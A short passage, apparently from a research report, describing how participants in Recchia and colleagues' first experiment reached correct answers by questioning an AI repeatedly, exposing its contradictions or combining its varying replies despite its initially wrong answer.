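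Repeated questioning helped some people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew contradictions out of the AI, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. Neither kind of success would have been possible if the AI had given the same wrong answer and the same supporting explanation every time.
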